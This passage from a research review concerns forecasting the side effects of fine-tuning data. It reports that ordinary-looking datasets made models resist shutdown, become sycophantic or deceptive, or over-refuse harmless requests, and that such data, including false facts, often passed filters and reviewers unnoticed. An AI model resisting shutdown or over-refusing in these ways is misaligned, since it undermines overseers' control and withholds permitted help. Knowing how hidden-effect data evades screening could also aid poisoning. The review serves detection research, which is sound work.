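The best share fell from 100% to 15% as training grew longer, while the best number of passes over the articles rose only from about two to five. The number of passes is $Th/n$, where $T$ is the training length, $h$ is the share and $n$ is the number of tokens in the source. A developer who used the shortest trial's 100% in the longest run would train the model on the same articles 32 times. By then, repeating them helps less than training on new web pages.

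The remedy is to shrink the small source in proportion to the run. A trial of one sixteenth the length uses one sixteenth of WikiText, so it makes $(T/16)\,h/(n/16)$ passes over that data, the same number as the full run. With this correction, the shortest trial gave 5% WikiText as the best amount, 10 percentage points from the right answer instead of 85.

Extrapolating the trend from several uncorrected trials also worked. With trials of two lengths, which together used 19% as many tokens as the full run, the predictions were about as accurate as those from the single corrected trial, which used 6%. For the smallest model, with 30 million parameters, the correction made the single-trial prediction worse, probably because a sixteenth of WikiText was too little for the model to learn from. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues mostly did one run per mixture and did not test models larger than 1.17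 billion parameters.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports the same trend for a music dataset in much longer pretraining runs. A share of 10% was best for runs of fewer than 30 billion tokens, but at 200 billion tokens the best share was between 2% and 5%.

Both experiments concern pretraining, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning. Suppose a developer with 300 refusals finds that 3% is the best share in a trial of 10,000 examples. In a full run of 100,000 examples, the developer can either keep the share at 3% by showing the model each refusal ten times, or show each refusal once and let the share fall to 0.3%. The trial tested neither option. To test the first, the developer would have to use only 30 of the refusals in the trial and show each ten times, and 30 may be too few to represent the rest.

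### Why small trials can rank datasets wrongly

Repetition isn't the only reason a trial can mislead. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found that a slight change in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, could reverse which of two pretraining datasets looked better. They explain this with an approximation for how one step of size $\eta$ changes the loss on test data:

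$$\Delta L \approx -a\eta + b\eta^2$$

Suppose a training step of size $s$ lowers the test loss by $as - bs^2$. The first term is larger when the training data pushes the weights in a direction that also helps on the test data. The second depends on how the loss curves and usually reduces the benefit of large steps. Suppose dataset A has $a=3$ and $b=10$, and dataset B has $a=2$ and $b=2$. With a step of 0.1, A lowers the loss by 0.20 and B by 0.18, so A looks better. With a step of 0.2, A still lowers it by 0.20, but B lowers it by 0.32.

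Comparing every dataset at the same learning rate can favour the one that happens to suit that rate. Developers normally tune the learning rate for the data they finally choose, so Wang, Wu and colleagues looked for a trial that would predict results after tuning. Very low learning rates worked best. Training a model of 125 million parameters at these rates gave almost the same ranking of 23 datasets as a tuned model of 1 billion parameters, with a rank correlation above 0.95.

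Under the right conditions, small models can therefore be good guides to how larger ones will behave. *Olmix* (2026) found that models with at least 15 million parameters ranked pretraining mixtures much as a 1-billion-parameter model did, with a rank correlation of about 0.9, while models with 1 million parameters were less reliable. *Olmix* and the learning-rate study both compared models after pretraining, where the main measure is how well they predict text. Neither tested whether a small model can identify the mixture at which a larger one starts to refuse harmless requests. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that small runs alone can't show whether their results will hold at a larger scale, so researchers have to check at least some of those results at the larger scale.

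### Searching for a good range

Even when trials are reliable, there are many possible mixtures to search. Seven sources can form 127 different sets, and setting their shares in steps of 10% gives 8,008 possible mixtures. *FastMix* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes finding the best one as an open problem. Of the earlier methods it compares, one trained 512 small models to find a mixture and another trained 64. The FastMix method trains a single model and adjusts the proportions during training, giving a source more weight when its gradient points in the same direction as the gradient on validation examples. In a fine-tuning test, its search took 2.2 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with more than 115 for the older methods, and produced a better model.

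The validation examples determine what this method can improve. A mixture tuned on mathematics also helped with code and science questions, but the search would not detect a rise in over-refusal unless the validation set included harmless requests with alarming wording. FastMix also treats doubling a source's weight as equivalent to drawing from it twice as often. The two are equivalent in average loss, but this ignores the effect of repetition, which was large with WikiText.

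Another approach is to find one mixture that works well overall. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026) trains a model on each task, measures how well it predicts the data for the other tasks, and calculates the proportions from these measurements. Its mixture did better than common rules of thumb in three model families. This is compatible with Siboni and Rostami's finding that the best mixture differs by target, because a mixture can do well on average without being the best for any one task.

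A range of good proportions may be easier to find than the single best one. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) examines how to divide a budget between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The best ratio for a small model was often not the best for a larger one, but the range of nearly optimal ratios carried over more reliably. The WikiText results also suggest that the exact optimum matters little. In the longest run, a 15% share gave the lowest loss, but its advantage over 20% was small enough to be due to chance.

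## How well side effects can be predicted before training

Predicting a side effect means identifying, before training a model on a dataset, which behaviours will change outside the data's subject. Checking each example separately can miss a cause that lies in the dataset as a whole. For example, if a dataset contains sensible refusals but no answered questions with similar wording, the model may learn to refuse harmless questions that resemble the refused ones.

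Developers also can't list every possible side effect in advance. A developer who adds refusals to the training data knows to test for over-refusal, but nobody would have thought to test whether rewarding playfulness would make a model keep mentioning goblins. Predicting whether a particular behaviour will change is therefore much easier than working out which behaviours to test.

### Ordinary-looking data with surprising effects

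Until recently, researchers knew of only a few dozen datasets with surprising side effects, too few to test any prediction method properly. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research lab Transluce, introduced 6,575 such datasets. Each contains about 150 prompts and answers, and training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on it makes the model more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, writing as if it were the 19th century or favouring academic careers. One dataset consists of everyday questions with ordinary answers, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism with repetitive apologies.

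The researchers scored how natural each dataset looked by showing GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, two complete datasets and asking which looked more like real training data for an assistant. They compared each dataset 16 times and converted the results into a chess-style rating. Many datasets scored as high as a sample of Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection. The combined ratings were much steadier than single verdicts, which were unreliable. Among pairs with a clear verdict in both orders, swapping the order changed the winner 42% of the time.

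A dataset counted as surprising if other models failed to predict its effect. In a multiple-choice test, three GPT-5.6 models each read the data and picked one of the eight behaviours. All three missed the intended behaviour for 20% of the datasets. In an open-ended test, Claude Opus 4.8 listed up to four possible side effects without seeing any options. Its best guess fully matched the intended behaviour for 19% of the datasets and partly matched it for another 37%.

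Ye and colleagues then tested 21 machine-learning researchers on 64 of the datasets. Most datasets changed several behaviours, so a guess counted as right if it named any of the eight that the data had induced. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with an expected 50% for random guessing. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three models, was right in 86%.

This scoring method overstates how well both the researchers and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted. Of the 64 datasets, 43 made the model resist shutdown, so always giving that answer would have scored 67%, more than the researchers did. GPT-5.6 Sol also usually gave that answer when it missed the intended behaviour. If only the intended behaviour counts, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 57% of the time and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% by chance. GPT-5.6 Sol evidently picked up real clues in the data that the researchers mostly missed.

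Some of the effects were weak. One dataset qualified even though the model trained on it showed signs of the intended behaviour in only 5 of 80 answers. Training on random samples of ordinary data also raised some behaviours above their original rate. For a later version of the collection, Ye and colleagues therefore trained 40 models on random samples of Tulu 3, and kept a dataset only if its effect was at least three standard deviations above the average for those models. When they retrained models on 540 of the datasets that had passed, only 66% passed again.

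These figures don't show how often ordinary data has surprising effects. The researchers searched for datasets that seemed natural but changed a behaviour in a way that predictions missed, so the collection proves that many such datasets exist, not that they are common. For the human study, they also picked equal numbers of datasets at each level of surprise. Everyone who made a prediction knew that the data had an effect and that the effect was on a list of eight. A developer with an ordinary dataset first has to decide whether anything will change, and a score of 86% on this test doesn't measure how often someone would predict a change that never happens.

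### Reading the data

Models are much worse at predicting whether fine-tuning will have a side effect at all. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a benchmark of more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks for the probability that fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase one kind of failure. To find the answers, they fine-tuned the models and tested them on 200 multiple-choice questions for each kind of failure, each with one misaligned option. A failure counted as increased if the model chose misaligned options significantly more often than before fine-tuning, and the increase was larger than harmless data would cause.

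The simplest forecaster is a leading model given 100 training examples and prompted for the probability that the failure will emerge. The table compares it with other methods on five models stronger than any used to develop the methods. AUROC is the chance that a forecaster assigns a higher probability to a random case where the failure emerged than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better.

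| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The model to be fine-tuned, predicting its own behaviour | 0.448 | not given here |
| 17 leading models, reading the data | 0.48 to 0.65 | not given here |
| An open model fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given four summary scores | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| A formula fitted to the same four scores | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The last method starts with GPT-5, which searches the whole dataset and reports patterns that might corrupt a model. A language model then reads the report and rates how coherently the data pushes towards each kind of failure. Finally, a logistic regression turns four numbers into a probability:

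$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(c_0+c_1\alpha+c_2\gamma+c_3B+c_4b)}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is how often this failure emerged in earlier training runs, $\gamma$ is the rating for this failure, $B$ is the dataset's highest rating for any failure, and $b$ is how often the model chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning. The constants $c_0$ to $c_4$ come from fitting the formula to past results.

Past results matter because fitting the formula to them calibrates its probabilities. Failures emerged in about 22% of the test cases, so always predicting 22% would give a Brier score of about 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases nearly as well as the formula when given the same four numbers, but its Brier score was worse than that of the constant prediction.

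Even the best forecaster would raise many false alarms. On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, it was right 69.7% of the time. If it were right 70% of the time for each outcome, and failures emerged in 22 of 100 cases, it would catch about 15 of the 22 failures. It would also flag about 23 of the 78 harmless cases, so only about 40% of its warnings would be correct.

The formula relies almost entirely on $B$, so it mostly predicts broad harm from data that looks strongly corrupt in some respect. That suits this benchmark, in which ten datasets were designed to demonstrate a failure and most of another 16 mixed such examples into real data. The results are weaker evidence about datasets in which every example is good.

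Chen and colleagues also used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. The four models they trained on the remaining data did at least as well on the multiple-choice tests as they did with any other filter the researchers tried. But the results were mixed when compared with deleting the same number of examples at random, and the benefit in open-ended audits of GPT-4.1 was too small to distinguish from chance.

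### Projecting the data onto a trait

A model's activations may contain information that someone reading the data would miss. In 2025, Runjin Chen and other researchers proposed screening data with persona vectors, which are directions in the activations that stand for traits such as malice or sycophancy. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, give the score for one training example as

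$$I(x,y) = v^{\top}\left[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\right]$$

The vector $v$ is the trait's direction and $a$ is the model's activation. The score compares the training response $y$ with the response $y'$ that the model would have written to the same prompt $x$. If the training response measures 3 along the sycophancy direction and the model's own response measures 1, the example scores 2 and should push the model towards sycophancy. If both measure 3, the example scores zero, because the model already answers that way.

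A faster version leaves out the model's own response. It scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 142 seconds for the full version. Influence functions, an older method that uses gradients to estimate how each example affected a trained model, took 1,161 seconds.

Kowal and colleagues tested the scores on four datasets, each made up of half harmless examples and half bad ones, such as harmful medical advice or mathematical mistakes. They removed the highest-scoring examples, retrained the model and measured how malicious its answers were. Both versions worked well when the bad examples were closely related to malice, as with medical advice, and often beat influence functions. They did worse on the mathematical mistakes, whose connection to malice a reader would also struggle to see. There, the version that needs less compute sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all,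 and the full version became less reliable.

Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, found a further limit on prediction. They took 12 recent events that a 27-billion-parameter model knew about and wrote two training sets for each, both asserting the same false outcome. They generated the answers in the first set by telling a model to assert the falsehood, and those in the second by describing to it a world in which the falsehood was true. They then removed these instructions and trained on only the questions and answers. The first set made the model more misaligned than the second for 11 of the 12 events.

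Persona vectors gave both false sets higher scores for dishonesty, manipulation and hallucination than matched sets with the true outcome. The scores did not separate the two false sets, so they could be used to detect the falsehood but not to predict how much harm training on it would do. Ordinary content filters did worse, flagging at most 2.2% of the examples in any false set, although they caught at least 76% of openly harmful medical and financial advice.

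The harm did track how strongly the model still believed the true outcome after training on the false one, but nobody can measure that beforehand. In a separate experiment with wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, how strongly the original model disbelieved the answers also predicted misalignment well. But disbelief before training can't explain the difference between two datasets that assert the same falsehood. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues point out that a true update looks false to a model if it contradicts what the model learned earlier. Correct new facts might therefore carry the same risk, though their experiments used only false facts and true controls.

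A persona vector also measures only a trait that someone has chosen in advance. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) partly avoid this limitation by using a sparse autoencoder to find features that differ significantly between the preferred and rejected responses in a preference dataset, then showing the list to a developer. They used this method to find that Dolci, the public preference data from the Olmo 3 project, made a model less resistant to jailbreaks. The method requires two contrasting responses to each prompt, which ordinary SFT data lacks.

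### Adding the data's average activation

Another method tries to imitate the effect of training without changing any weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, ran each training example through the original model, recorded the activation at the last token in every layer and averaged the results. They then added this average to the model's activations while it answered test questions:

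$$\tilde a^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \frac{\kappa}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i^{(l)}$$

Here $a^{(l)}$ is the activation in layer $l$ for the test question, $h_i^{(l)}$ is the activation for training example $i$, and $\kappa$ sets the strength of the addition. If the altered model names pandas as its favourite animal more often, the method predicts that training on the data will have the same effect.

The researchers tested this on data that seemed unrelated to a preference but shifted it after fine-tuning. Keyword searches and GPT-4o had found nothing suspicious in the data. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each favourite.

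| Favourite | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two predictions are close, but the third misses most of a very large change and the fourth is in the wrong direction. Even the two close predictions are not true forecasts, because Wang, Xu and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result. A developer who hasn't trained the model can't know which strength is best. In the Reagan test, a strength of 2 gave predictions of about 20%, while a strength of 3 made the model produce nonsense and lowered the predictions to between 0% and 12%.

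The method was no better at ranking datasets by their effect on safety. It correctly predicted that two sets of harmless-looking general instructions and two sets of code would make the model less safe. But it predicted larger increases in unsafe answers for the general instructions, when the code caused the larger increases. One reason may be that averaging discards the relationship between prompts and responses. A dataset whose responses refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones could have much the same average as one whose responses do the opposite. Wang, Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of mixing biased and ordinary data would be harder to predict.

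### Short probe runs

The most accurate forecasts come from a short trial run of the training, but they predict only the final test score, which is simpler to predict than side effects. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for 100 steps and records ten measurements, such as how fast the loss falls and how much the gradients vary. A set of decision trees, fitted to the results of earlier runs, then predicts the score from these measurements and 14 properties of the dataset, including its size, how repetitive it is and how predictable it is to the model.

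They developed the method with more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5 7B. On 370 runs not used for fitting, the typical error was 1.47 percentage points, and 95.1% of predictions fell within 3 points of the true score. In an illustrative case with ten planned runs, six of which would fail, stopping those six early cut computing time from about 30 hours to 18.7.

These forecasts predict performance on a chosen task, mainly a test of general knowledge. To predict over-refusal the same way, researchers would first have to measure it in hundreds of finished runs, and they would need separate measurements for every other side effect. Some side effects also appear too late for a short probe to detect. Gekhman and colleagues saw factual accuracy rise before it fell, and emergent misalignment can be undetectable for the first few thousand examples.

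Longer probes help less and less. Luo, Wang and Tang (2026), in *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction*, divide the expected squared error after a probe of length $c$ into two parts:

$$R(c) \approx R_{\text{fixed}} + K c^{-\rho}$$

The first part remains however long the probe is. The second part shrinks as the probe gets longer, at a rate that depends on the task. $K$ and $\rho$ are constants. If $\rho$ is 1, doubling the probe's length halves the second part, but if $\rho$ is 0.5, halving it takes a probe four times as long. The formula describes a late, stable phase of training, so it doesn't rule out sudden changes earlier.

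### Compared with training and testing

For a small model, it is often simpler to train it and measure the result. Fine-tuning Qwen3 14B on the panda data took 42 minutes on one graphics processor, while predicting the outcome from average activations took seven and a half minutes. Saving about half an hour is hardly worth the risk of predicting 22% when the measured result would be 98%. Forecasts are more valuable when a training run is expensive, when there are many datasets to compare, or when a developer would rather not create a harmful model even as a test. But good forecasts can also require a lot of training, and Siboni and Rostami's relied on hundreds of earlier runs.

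Training a smaller model first is a reasonable compromise. Ye and colleagues found the Transluce datasets using a single small model, and 72% of the datasets had the same side effect in all five other models they tried, including one with 14 billion parameters. The figure was 84% for datasets whose effect every multiple-choice reader had predicted and 53% for those whose effect no reader had predicted. A small trial is therefore less reliable for unexpected side effects, which are the ones a developer most needs it to catch.

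Training a model and then testing it reveals only the effects that someone tests for, which is how OpenAI's checks missed sycophancy. Most forecasts have the same weakness. Someone has to choose a trait to use a persona vector, name a failure to use a trained forecaster, and supply test questions to use the average-activation method. Distance from the training data doesn't identify the effect either.

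Asking a model for open-ended guesses is one of the few methods that can suggest something new to test. Ye and colleagues checked such guesses against 18 behaviours, and the match rate was 19% for behaviours that the dataset had induced and 7% for those it hadn't. The guesses are too unreliable for deciding whether to train, but a wrong one only means running an extra test.

### What a developer can do now

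For a developer who wants to add 300 refusals to a fine-tuning set, the most informative check is an ablation that replaces the refusals with 300 randomly chosen ordinary examples, with several seeds for each version. Both versions have the same number of added examples, so the comparison accounts for changes that any extra data would cause.

The tests should cover much more than refusal. A developer can combine standard benchmarks with automated audits, and add tests for side effects that a model suggests after reading the data. Testing 40 behaviours with a 5% false-alarm rate for each would produce about two false alarms even if nothing had changed, so any apparent effect needs a second check with new seeds and new prompts. Audits also need prompts that match the training data in format and subject, to catch conditional misalignment.

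Matched contrast examples can help developers both find a side effect and reduce it. For each kind of refused request, the developer writes harmless prompts with the same wording, layout and length, and answers them helpfully. The developer adds some of these to the training mixture and keeps the rest as a test. If the model still refuses to explain how to blow up a balloon, the mixture needs more answered requests of that kind.
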